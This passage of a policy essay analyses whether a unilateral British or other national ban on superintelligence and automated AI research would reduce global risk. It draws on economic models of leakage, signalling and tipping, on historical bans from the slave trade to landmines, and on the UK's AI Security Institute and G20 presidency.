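One country's ban might give other governments something to coordinate on. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who want to make the same choice but cannot easily confer tend to settle on whichever option stands out, which he called a focal point. If several governments would stop pursuing superintelligence as long as the others did, an existing law would give them a definition to agree on and a group to join.

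Browne's argument relies most on standing. Other countries can easily dismiss a government that asks them to stop something it allows at home. A domestic ban removes that objection but doesn't give the government anything to offer in return.

Finally, a ban may change what companies do in other countries. A company that sells in many countries sometimes follows the strictest country's rules everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making several. This can happen when a law controls what companies sell, but ControlAI's draft mostly controls what they do in Britain. An American company could keep selling ordinary models to British customers while it worked on superintelligence in California. Companies that lose a line of business at home may also lobby for the same restrictions on foreign rivals.

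### What a cheap ban reveals

A government can say it is alarmed even when it isn't. An action is better evidence of alarm if it requires a sacrifice that a government would not make if it were only pretending. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

Suppose foreign observers think there is a 30% chance that a government is really alarmed about superintelligence and a 70% chance that it mainly wants good headlines. The government then passes a ban. How much the ban should change their estimate depends on how likely each kind of government was to pass one.

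| Cost of the ban | Chance an alarmed government passes it | Chance an unalarmed government passes it | Observers' new estimate that it is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Low | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| High | 60% | 3% | 90% |

A ban is not evidence that a government is alarmed if the government gives up nothing by passing it. To be convincing, a ban must require a sacrifice that an unalarmed government wouldn't make for the headlines but an alarmed one would make for the ban itself. This makes the dilemma worse for small host countries. Because they host little of what a ban would stop, their bans have little direct effect and are also weak evidence of what they believe.

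A ban could cost a country more than lost investment. If Donald Trump threatened tariffs over a British ban and Britain passed it anyway, other governments would learn much more about Britain's commitment than if nobody had objected. A ban on automated AI research would also be a stronger signal than a ban on superintelligence alone, because it would restrict work that companies are doing now.

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) formalises the signalling argument for pollution. In the model, countries are unsure how much it costs to cut emissions, but the cost is similar everywhere. One country pays to find out. The others can't check its report, so it can convince them only by making cuts itself. If it has learned that cuts are cheap, it makes large ones, and the others respond by cutting more. A first move is less likely to be worthwhile if costs differ between countries or if the first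 mover's information is poor. If a country's costs are unrelated to the others' costs, it would rather have them believe that its costs are high, because they would then expect it to cut less and would make larger cuts themselves.

A later version, Brandt (2013), is closer to the case of superintelligence because the first mover knows something about the damage that other countries don't. A credible unilateral cut in emissions shows them that the first mover expects a lot of damage, so they cut more and total emissions fall.

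Both versions require the first mover to know something that the others don't. Britain might have that advantage over most countries, but less so over the United States, which has its own testing centre and most of the leading developers. Canada or Australia would therefore learn more from a British ban than the United States would.

Brandt also describes a "curse" on the country that goes first. If several countries are considering a ban, the first to act will tend to be the one with the highest estimate of how many others will follow, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A government about to ban superintelligence to set an example should therefore probably lower its estimate of how many others will follow.

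A ban that requires little sacrifice can still influence other countries when they all want the same outcome. People believe a neighbouring country's announcement about which side of the road it drives on, even though it sacrifices nothing to prove it, because it would gain nothing by lying. Browne thinks superintelligence is a bit like this. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so in principle all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition.

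Whether he is right depends on what the leading countries think they would lose by stopping. In the Trust outcome of Roussel and colleagues' model, where each country will pause if it believes the other will, a public act that demands little could be enough if it changed expectations. But if a catastrophe seems less harmful, no number of bans elsewhere would make the follower's promises believable. Even in the Trust outcome, the United States and China need to form expectations about each other, and a British ban is hardly evidence of what either will do, though it might help by giving them an occasion to negotiate.

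### When a first move makes others do less

Induced impact can also be negative. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, shows this with a model of two polluting countries. If country *i* cuts its emissions by *qᵢ* and the total cut is *q*, then

net benefit to country *i* = *Bᵢ*(*q*) − *Cᵢ*(*qᵢ*)

The benefit *B* depends on everyone's cuts, while the cost *C* depends only on the country's own. Each further unit cut brings less benefit and costs more than the one before. Every country cuts until one more unit would cost it more than it would gain.

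Now suppose that one country cuts more than this, in order to set an example. The other country is better protected, so its own last few cuts are no longer worth their cost. For each extra unit that the first country cuts, the second changes its cut by

*B*″ / (*C*″ − *B*″)

where *B*″ and *C*″ are the rates at which the marginal benefit and marginal cost change. *B*″ is negative and *C*″ is positive, so the answer is always between −1 and 0. If the two rates are equal in size, the answer is −½, and when the first country cuts ten more units the second takes back five. The example still does some good, but only half as much as it seems to.

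The result can be worse if the countries later negotiate, because a country that has already made cuts has less left to offer. In a simplified example, country B gains £3 billion from each unit that country A cuts and loses £2 billion on each unit it cuts itself. A can cut ten units at most. If A has cut nothing yet, it can offer B cuts worth £30 billion, and B would be willing to cut up to 15 units in return. If A has already cut six units and won't reverse them, it can offer only four more, worth £12 billion to B, and B would cut six at most. The largest possible total cut falls from 25 units to 16, including the six A had already made.

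Hoel finds that a unilateral cut can leave total emissions higher than if the country had acted selfishly. He concludes that it might not be sensible for environmental groups to push their own government to make such a cut.

Brandt points out that the model gives the first mover a fixed extra benefit from its own cuts without explaining why. A country that understood how others would respond would not try to set an example in this way. Trade also complicates the result. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to foreign cuts into free riding, leakage and the effect of changes in income. Because richer countries tend to choose stricter environmental policies, the income effect can work against the other two, and a country may even respond by making cuts of its own.

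### When a few movers bring in the rest

In Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther's tipping models, precautions taken by some can make precautions more worthwhile for others. For example, an airline that screens its own baggage is still in danger from unscreened bags transferred from other airlines, so screening is worth more to each airline when the others do it too. Everyone taking precautions and nobody taking them can then both be stable. There may also be a small group, called the tipping set, whose members can make precautions worthwhile for everyone else if they all take them. Heal and Kunreuther suggest that climate negotiations could have a tipping set too.

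As an example, suppose that ten countries are deciding whether to ban something, and each gains

*m* − 3.5

from its own ban, where *m* is the number of other countries with a ban. A country that bans alone loses 3.5. If four ban together, each loses only 0.5, and a fifth country now gains 0.5 by joining. The others then join as well, and all ten end up gaining 5.5. Any four countries are a tipping set. One country acting alone achieves nothing, unless its ban helps to recruit the other three.

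In the example, all countries are alike, but in AI they are very unequal. Suppose instead that eight of the ten have these payoffs, but the other two are great powers that will each ban only if all nine others have. If four small countries ban, the other four still follow, but neither great power does, because each is waiting for the other. If the two powers are the United States and China, about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the coalition.

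Hoel's result depends on the assumption that one country's ban makes the next country's ban less worthwhile, and the tipping result depends on the opposite assumption. For superintelligence, there are reasons to expect either effect.

The danger of superintelligence gives each country more reason to ban it once others have. If a single uncontrolled system would be a catastrophe for everyone, a country gains little by stopping while an equally reckless rival continues, but much more once that rival has stopped. But a country that stops also leaves more chips, researchers and customers for those that continue, and improves their chances of gaining whatever benefits superintelligence might bring.

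In Roussel and colleagues' model, the first effect is stronger, because it takes far less fear of a catastrophe to make the trailing country pause when its rival pauses than when its rival races. So Hoel's assumption seems wrong for the two leading countries, although China may not be worried enough to pause even if its rival does.

In either model, other countries' response depends on how much the first ban changes their payoffs. An American ban would change China's payoffs a lot, while a British ban would barely change them. This part of induced impact therefore grows with a country's share of frontier development, as direct impact does. To influence others, a small country has to rely on the text of its ban, its diplomacy and any information the ban reveals.

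### Five earlier bans

The historical evidence is mixed. The first four cases in the table began with one country. The fifth is a treaty among countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up, so it is a useful test of how much countries that give up little can influence those that have the weapons.

| Ban | First mover's share of the activity | Cost to the first mover | What others did | Evidence that the ban caused it |
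|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade, Britain, 1807 | 52% of the Atlantic trade | About 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years | Took over the business, then gave it up over six decades | Weak for example, strong for British payments and force |
| Biological weapons, US, 1969 | One of the two main programmes | Low | Signed a treaty in 1972, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded | Fair for the treaty, none for Soviet restraint |
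| CFCs in aerosols, Sweden and others, 1978 | Very small for Sweden; about 40% of all CFC use for the US | Low | Some quick bans, weaker European limits, a treaty in 1987 | Weak for Sweden, fair for the US |
| Landmines, Belgium, 1995 | Close to zero by then | Low | 122 countries signed a treaty in 1997, without the US, Russia or China | Fair, alongside other causes |
| Nuclear weapons, treaty of 2017 | Zero | Low | More than 70 countries joined, none with nuclear weapons | None for the size of arsenals |

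**Britain and the slave trade.** This is the best evidence that a leading country will sometimes ban its own industry at great cost. According to Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, British ships carried 52% of the people transported in the Atlantic slave trade between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, which depended on slave labour. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the trade cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, as well as about 5,000 lives. (The separate items in their table add up to slightly more, 1.95%.)

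British politicians expected other nations to follow quickly, which is a good example of Brandt's curse. Instead, American, French and Spanish traders took over the markets. About 683,000 enslaved people crossed the Atlantic in the decade to 1810, about 600,000 in the next decade and about 694,000 in the 1820s. The trade might have grown even more without the British ban, since demand for sugar was rising. Still, leakage was clearly very high, even though Britain had carried more than half of the trade before its ban. Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15% by 1850.

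Pressure eventually worked. Britain paid Portugal and Spain large sums, negotiated treaties that let its navy search foreign ships, and fought a short war against Brazil in 1850. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* describes treaties, enforced by international and national courts, as central to the effort. The early treaties allowed the navy to seize a ship only if it had slaves on board, so traders kept fully equipped ships waiting off the coast until the patrols had gone. From 1835, treaties began to cover ships carrying shackles or unusually large stores of water and food. This was in effect a ban on precursors, and Britain needed it for much the same reason that ControlAI's draft covers earlier stages of development.

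Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. Britain's diplomatic, legal and naval work cost 0.05% of national income a year. That was about 3% of the total cost of the campaign, most of which came from the business Britain gave up. So a country that has already paid for a ban may find it fairly cheap to push others to follow, if it has the power to do so, as Britain did in the nineteenth century with the world's strongest navy.

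The British case is strong evidence against premise 3 as a universal rule, because self-interest doesn't seem to explain why Britain kept trying to suppress the slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols. The study found that members supported the patrols mainly because they morally opposed the trade. Kaufmann and Pape add that the abolitionists saw the slave trade as one part of a corrupt society at home, and that mainstream politicians sometimes needed the abolitionists' votes. Kaufmann and Pape think such expensive moral action is very rare. But a ban on superintelligence would also have a selfish motive, because it is meant to protect the country that passes it.

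In November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. A six-month government review had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage, so the country gave up little by renouncing them. The military destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972.

Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a draft treaty a few months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. According to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two superpowers then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspections. At the end of 1971, months before the treaty was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own weapons programme, which continued for years in violation of the treaty.

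The American decision probably made the treaty easier to reach, but it didn't change the behaviour of the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. This may be partly because the Soviets didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. The renunciation was a poor signal because it gave up little and nobody could inspect it. The United States could tolerate being deceived because it didn't think it needed the weapons it had given up. If it banned superintelligence and China secretly kept developing it, the loss could be far greater. Drafting treaty text may also be a weak way to influence other countries, since the countries with the most to hide removed the parts of the British draft that would have exposed them.

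**CFCs in aerosols.** Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers used them to propel sprays from cans. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) says that Sweden was the first country to ban this use, in January 1978, that Canada, Norway and Denmark quickly followed, and that the United States acted in March.

The dates make it doubtful that Sweden's decision led other countries to act. American agencies had proposed their own phase-out of fluorocarbon aerosols in 1977, and the United States had hosted an international meeting on the subject that April. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), a notice from the American environmental regulator, Sweden was not due to start its phase-out until June 1979, when the American one was almost complete. Canada was relying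 on voluntary cuts in late 1978 and still working on its rules. All these governments were responding to the same scientific findings, and Sweden may simply have been the first to announce a decision.

The cost was low because companies had alternatives. The CPSC, the American consumer safety regulator, noted that most aerosols outside the product groups it listed already used other propellants. Even so, the largest remaining users did not follow. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) put Europe's share of world CFC consumption at about 40%, roughly equal to America's, with 70 to 80% of it in aerosols. European sprays therefore used around 30% of the world's output. The European Economic Community set only partial limits in 1980. That year, the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) still recorded differences between American and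 British scientific conclusions, and a country with its own experts can easily ignore another's warning about danger.

In *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Hammitt (2009) considers the national bans on CFC spray cans inadequate and says countries acted together after the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in the 1980s. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The American ban may have helped indirectly, because American manufacturers had already lost their aerosol business and so had a reason to want rules that also bound their European competitors.

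In March 1995, Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel mines by law. It had once been a significant producer, but its main manufacturer had already stopped making them, so the ban cost the country little. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning the mines.

Belgium also hosted a conference in Brussels in June 1997 where many governments committed themselves to signing a treaty banning landmines, which supports the argument about standing. But the international campaign against landmines had begun in 1992, the United States had suspended exports that year, and Canada, not Belgium, invited governments back to Ottawa to sign. Belgium's law probably made the treaty a little more likely or a little earlier, though nobody can say by how much.

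The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but some of them changed their behaviour anyway, and exports of mines almost disappeared. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty. They had accepted the ban when they thought they didn't need mines, and changed their minds when they felt threatened by Russia. Countries that join a ban on superintelligence while they have little to give up might also leave if a threat appears.

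**The nuclear ban treaty.** In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and it came into force in 2021. Nearly all its members had already promised, under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to acquire such weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined. China's arsenal has grown rapidly since then. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually stigmatise the weapons, and it has given some banks and pension funds a reason not to invest in their manufacturers. But there is no sign so far that it has caused any country to disarm. For a small host country, this is the most discouraging of the five cases, because the nuclear-armed states ignored a treaty that had a clear text, wide membership and active diplomacy behind it.

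### Why famous cases mislead

These five cases overrepresent bans that spread, because people write histories of those, while bans that nobody copied tend to go unrecorded. Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004, hardly any other country followed, and it lifted the ban in 2021. There must be many such laws, and without counting them nobody can calculate how often a first ban succeeds. The five cases can show that some outcomes are possible, such as a small country helping to start a treaty within three years, but not that they are likely.

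Which country counts as the first mover depends partly on hindsight. In 1792 Denmark passed a law banning its own slave trade from 1803, well before the British ban. It had a small share of the trade and expected Britain to act soon. Hardly anyone credits Denmark with ending the Atlantic slave trade, and someone who studied it as the first mover would conclude that early bans by countries with little trade to lose achieve very little.

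In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists several ways in which AI differs from these precedents. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies do most AI development. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and people do not yet agree that AI is dangerous at all, whereas they agree that biological weapons are. AI also involves far more money. Scher puts the CFC market around the time of the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion and Nvidia's value at $4 trillion. One figure is the size of a market and the other is a company's share value, so they are not directly comparable. Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was.

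One of his differences favours a ban. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would destroy its owner too. If governments came to believe this, they would have a much better reason to follow a first mover than the nuclear powers had in 2017. A ban by a country that gives up little is unlikely to persuade them, but strong evidence might, as the ozone hole persuaded governments that CFCs were dangerous.

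Partial success is also less useful with superintelligence than with landmines. Every country that gives up landmines saves some people from injury, even if Russia keeps using them, but a ban on superintelligence that 160 countries have joined could still fail because of one that hasn't. The slave trade was closer to the superintelligence case, since traders could switch to the flag of any country that still tolerated them, and Britain had to pursue the holdouts one by one.

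That took 60 years. The Montreal Protocol came nine years after the first aerosol bans, and the landmine treaty came less than three years after Belgium's law. A first ban on superintelligence might have time to spread in one of these ways if superintelligence is 20 years away. If it is two years away, the ban would have to spread faster than any of these did, and to countries that mostly stayed out of the landmine treaty.

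## The United Kingdom and other hosts of frontier laboratories

Britain probably hosts more frontier AI research than any country except the United States and China, but American companies own most of it. France, Canada and Israel host less, and the United Arab Emirates hosts mainly the computers that run it. Each of these countries can escape the dilemma only if the work would be hard to move or other governments would follow its example.

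### Google DeepMind in London

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, Google's AI research team in California, in 2023. The combined laboratory has its headquarters in London and teams in several countries, and builds Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. Press reports from 2025 put its staff at roughly 6,000 worldwide, about 2,000 of them in Britain.

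Much less of Google DeepMind's compute seems to be in Britain. Google doesn't publish where it trains Gemini, but its largest known AI data centres are in the United States. Its data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, opened in 2025 to serve cloud customers and products such as Search and Maps. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the most powerful public supercomputer in Britain when it opened that year, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. In December 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate, Google DeepMind was using about 290 times as much compute as Isambard-AI has.

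Britain's share of frontier development therefore depends on whether one counts chips or people. Google DeepMind uses about 26% of the compute of the five big American developers. If its research is spread across countries in proportion to its staff, about a third of that, or 9% of the five developers' work, depends on people in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic also have researchers in London, which would raise the 9% a little. Britain's share by chip location is probably well under 1%.

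### What the draft would reach

ControlAI's draft would still allow most ordinary work in London. Researchers could still design a new model, use AI to write code that they then approve, and train the model on American chips, as long as they took the required precautions against dangerous skills. But the draft's crime of pursuing automated AI research would cover some existing projects.

The clearest example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person writes a program that scores solutions to a problem. Gemini models then propose changes to some code, the scoring program tests each version, and the system builds on the best ones, often for many rounds. Google said AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule jobs in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a part of Gemini's own training code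 by 23%, cutting total training time by 1%.

Using AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini looks like AI research in which an AI shapes the methods. It would be legal if a person had approved those methods before each "material stage". If a whole run counts as one stage, the person who wrote the scoring program has approved its methods. If each new design counts as a stage, nobody has approved the methods before each one, and the laboratory might be committing a crime punishable by up to life in prison. A prosecutor would also have to show that the aim was for AI to do a substantial part of the research. That is easier to argue about a general research agent than about a tool for speeding up one piece of code.

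Under section 6 of ControlAI's draft, the same offence covers AI that designs specialised hardware for AI. Google has used AlphaChip, a DeepMind system, to lay out several generations of its AI chips. A system that can lay out chips is far from being able to overthrow a government, but using one to do so without staged approval would break the proposed law.

The rules on dangerous skills would affect security research. Google's Big Sleep, a joint project of DeepMind and the company's security researchers, searches software for unknown flaws so that they can be fixed. The draft's definition of the hacking skill requires an AI to gain unauthorised access by itself, which Big Sleep is not meant to do. But finding a flaw is most of the work of exploiting it, and a good purpose would not be a defence under the draft. Developers would at least have to manage the overlap between finding flaws and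 exploiting them.

AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would probably be unaffected, because scientists use it to answer questions and it doesn't design or obtain anything dangerous by itself. So the ban would affect a small part of what Google DeepMind does today, though that part is growing quickly if the AI Security Institute is right about the trend.

### How easily Google could move it

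American ownership of a British laboratory makes leakage faster and cheaper. An independent laboratory that wanted to leave would need new premises and possibly new investors. Google already has AI researchers, managers and chips in California, so it could assign a forbidden project to them immediately. The code and model weights may already be in American data centres.

People would be slower to move. American immigration law lets companies transfer managers and staff with specialised knowledge from a foreign office, usually after a year's employment, but many researchers have families and homes in London. DeepMind has stayed there for 12 years under American ownership, which suggests its founders and staff value the city. Researchers who stayed could work on permitted projects, and Google could hire replacements elsewhere. Google also has AI researchers in Zurich, Paris and Canada, so nobody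 would have to move to California to continue the banned work.

Under the draft, Google could not safely avoid the ban by moving its experiments abroad while still making the decisions in Britain. The territorial limit in section 38 counts "organisational steps" as well as technical ones, and a court may consider who approved the funding, set the technical goals or could end the project. Executives in London who directed automated research in California might therefore still be breaking British law.

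If Britain stopped all frontier development and Google replaced half of the lost work within a year, the five big developers would lose about 4% of their combined research. If Google replaced 80%, they would lose less than 2%. ControlAI's draft ban is much narrower and would remove less. The delay to the frontier would be close to zero in all these cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on in the United States.

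### What Britain would lose

The direct economic loss to Britain would be small. If Google DeepMind's 2,000 British staff cost an average of £400,000 each, including bonuses and shares, which is only a guess, the payroll would be £800 million a year, or about 0.03% of British GDP. Even a ban on all frontier development would cost the country less than that, since many of the staff would find other well-paid work in London.

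A ban could also weaken the research community around the laboratory, though this loss is harder to measure. Former DeepMind researchers have founded many AI companies, and universities, start-ups and government, including the AI Security Institute, all hire from the same pool. If the best researchers concluded that the most interesting work had become illegal in Britain, fewer would come, including people who would never have worked on superintelligence. A narrow ban might not have this effect, but an unclear one could, because researchers choosing between London and Zurich won't wait for a court to decide what "material stage" means.

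If the United States retaliated with a trade dispute, Britain could lose many times the payroll.

### The bill in Parliament

The government's response to Sobel's bill gives some evidence of how it sees these costs. It declined to support the bill on 8 September 2026, the day Sobel introduced it, but was considering narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

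Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, about 5% of the two Houses, wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, asking him to change his mind. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists 15 former ministers among them, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from several parties and asked Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing". Sobel counts over 125 parliamentarians in a wider group, but they support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

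The second reading, the first stage at which MPs can debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's calendar listed the bill 12th of 28. On such Fridays debate ends at 2.30pm, and any bill MPs have not reached can advance only if nobody objects. ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) reports that even the first bill on the list, on housing, stalled, and that its sponsor blamed ministers.

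MPs almost certainly did not debate the superintelligence bill that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Most likely, someone objected to the bill or Sobel postponed it. Either way, Parliament did not reject the bill on its merits, so foreign governments can learn little from the result.

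Under Premise 3, countries ban alone only when they would lose little by it, but the government's refusal is a reminder that even such a ban may not be worth passing. Ministers might expect losses beyond the payroll, from American retaliation or damage to Britain's reputation with investors. They might also expect almost no benefit. When peers proposed emergency powers to switch off dangerous AI systems, the Cabinet Office replied that blocking access would not stop others developing or misusing AI elsewhere, Mondaq reports. This argument about leakage applies at least as well to a ban on development.

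But leakage counts only against the direct impact of a ban. The same government is now asking the whole G20 to accept limits on AI, so it evidently believes Britain can influence what happens elsewhere. The disagreement with Sobel is partly about whether Britain needs its own ban to have that influence.

If Parliament passed the bill against the government's wishes, the law might influence other governments less than its supporters hoped. It would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition that the cabinet did not believe in, and other governments would notice. A government that first refused a ban and then adopted one after seeing new evidence would be much more persuasive.

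### The AI Security Institute

Britain's strongest claim to influence is probably the AI Security Institute (AISI), which can test unreleased models from the leading American companies. A government without such an institute has to rely on published results or what companies choose to tell it. Sobel argued in LabourList that AISI had inspired similar bodies abroad, including the American testing centre and a Chinese network of safety organisations. Britain achieved this kind of induced impact without a ban.

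AISI's warnings can reach other governments directly. In a letter that Burnham made public on 30 November, the institute said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI also believed AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain".

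The letter weakens one reason for a ban. A ban can signal to foreign governments that Britain knows something worrying, but Britain can also publish what it knows. A ban would add evidence that ministers believe the warning enough to accept losses by acting on it. That might be useful, because AISI expresses enough uncertainty that a foreign official could read the same letter as a reason to wait.

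AISI's access is also fragile because, as the Commons business committee found, it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training and block the release of unsafe models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In LabourList, Sobel instead proposed making AISI the regulator that enforces a ban.

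The committee's version seems better for British influence. A company that lets scientists test its unreleased models may be less willing to show them to people who could prosecute its London staff. The draft's inspectors could demand access to a system, but the staff and premises of American companies are mostly outside their jurisdiction. If a ban led those companies to stop cooperating, AISI would know less about frontier models and British warnings would be less useful.

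The companies might keep cooperating anyway, because AISI finds weaknesses they want to fix and the draft would still let them sell ordinary models to British customers. Nobody has tested which motive is stronger.

The draft might also make some of AISI's most valuable work unlawful, unless ministers or the courts read the offence narrowly. It forbids activities designed to materially improve a model's ability to hack, has no express exception for safety testing, and binds the Crown. To measure that ability, testers usually give a model tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training, because it may do badly at first and much better with help. An exception for authorised testing would solve this problem without making the ban much weaker.

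### The G20 presidency and the Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host a leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The presidency lets Britain choose priorities, draft texts and convene ministers throughout the year. Most other countries considering a ban would have to persuade someone else to put it on the G20's agenda.

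Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that he wanted the summit to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, with bad actors kept away from it.

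None of them is a ban, but the statement also says that humans must always keep control of AI, and it names AI that improves itself without human direction as the main danger. A strict agreement on that principle could closely resemble ControlAI's rule on automated research, while a loose one might require only that a person be able to press a stop button. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government that wants to lead on AI regulation but is struggling to agree how far the rules should go, which makes the loose version easier to imagine.

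A British ban should get credit only for changes in other countries' conduct beyond what the compact and Britain's other current efforts would have achieved. Those changes could be a stricter compact, or a few governments willing to pass bans of their own. Burnham already has the presidency and is offering AISI's help to other countries, and AISI will publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The November Budget also included another £500 million for work such as testing frontier AI and defending public services from AI-enabled attacks.

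A ban might also make the compact harder to agree. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, the Associated Press reports. Britain may have a better chance of getting him to sign transparency rules than a prohibition. The G20 can proceed without the United States. It did so in Johannesburg in November 2025, when the Americans boycotted the summit and most of the other members backed a declaration, though Argentina declined to endorse it. An American absence would matter more for superintelligence than for most subjects, because the agreement would leave out the country with nearly all the leading developers.

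Britain's record is mixed. In 2023 it got both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that China, France and Canada accepted. A domestic ban would make a British call for restraint more consistent, but so would a narrower binding law of the kind the committee wants, and Britain would give up less.

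Timing would also limit a ban's effect. A ban passed early in 2027 could influence a year of negotiations, but one passed late in the year would come after most of the text was settled. The Straits Times reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait for the November summit before acting.

Britain therefore has unusual influence for a country with so little frontier compute, but it already has most of that influence without a ban. The case for a ban as the next step is strongest if other governments are holding back because they doubt British sincerity. A British ban would not address their reason if they are holding back because of a race with a rival, as the United States seems to be.

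### France and Canada

France's leading laboratory, Mistral AI, is domestically owned, unlike Britain's. Three French researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. In September 2025, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in the company at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of building a godlike AI.

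A French ban on superintelligence would interrupt little of Mistral's current work, but limits on automated research could hurt the company as its rivals automated theirs. Mistral could move some staff to another European Union country without visas and serve its customers from there. France would bear a larger share of the lost profit than Britain would under a British ban. It would also lose more independence, since the French government sees Mistral as an alternative to relying on American AI.

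France would have the most influence through the European Union. An EU law could bind 27 countries, including most of the places in Europe where French researchers would go, so it would both spread the ban and reduce leakage. France cannot pass such a law by itself, but EU officials would notice if it supported one, because in 2023 the French government fought to weaken the EU's rules on large AI models, partly to protect companies like Mistral. However, the EU as a whole has only a small share of the world's frontier compute.

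Canada has contributed to AI mostly through its researchers. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton developed many of the methods behind modern AI and trained many younger researchers. Canada also has Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models mainly for businesses, but it has no frontier laboratory.

A Canadian ban on superintelligence would stop very little. Academic researchers could continue much of their work, and those who wanted to do forbidden research could move to the United States, as many already have. Ilya Sutskever, for example, studied under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto before helping to found OpenAI. The main drawback of a ban would be the risk of American retaliation, which matters more to Canada than to almost any other country because most of its exports go to the United States.

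Canada has experience starting treaties, such as the one on landmines. Hinton and Bengio are also among the best-known supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence, and Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety that began at the Bletchley summit. They would have the same authority without a Canadian law. A ban might help Canada host negotiations, but Canada has neither Britain's presidency nor an institute with comparable access to unreleased models.

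### Israel and the United Arab Emirates

Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has offices in Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had a few dozen employees at most and no product. The company says it plans to build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything else.

A ban by outcome would affect Safe Superintelligence immediately. The company would have to stop pursuing its purpose in Israel, whereas Mistral could comply and continue most of its business. The draft does not accept good intentions as a defence, so the company could not excuse its work by saying that it aims to build superintelligence safely. It could easily move, though, because its team is small and it already has an office in California.

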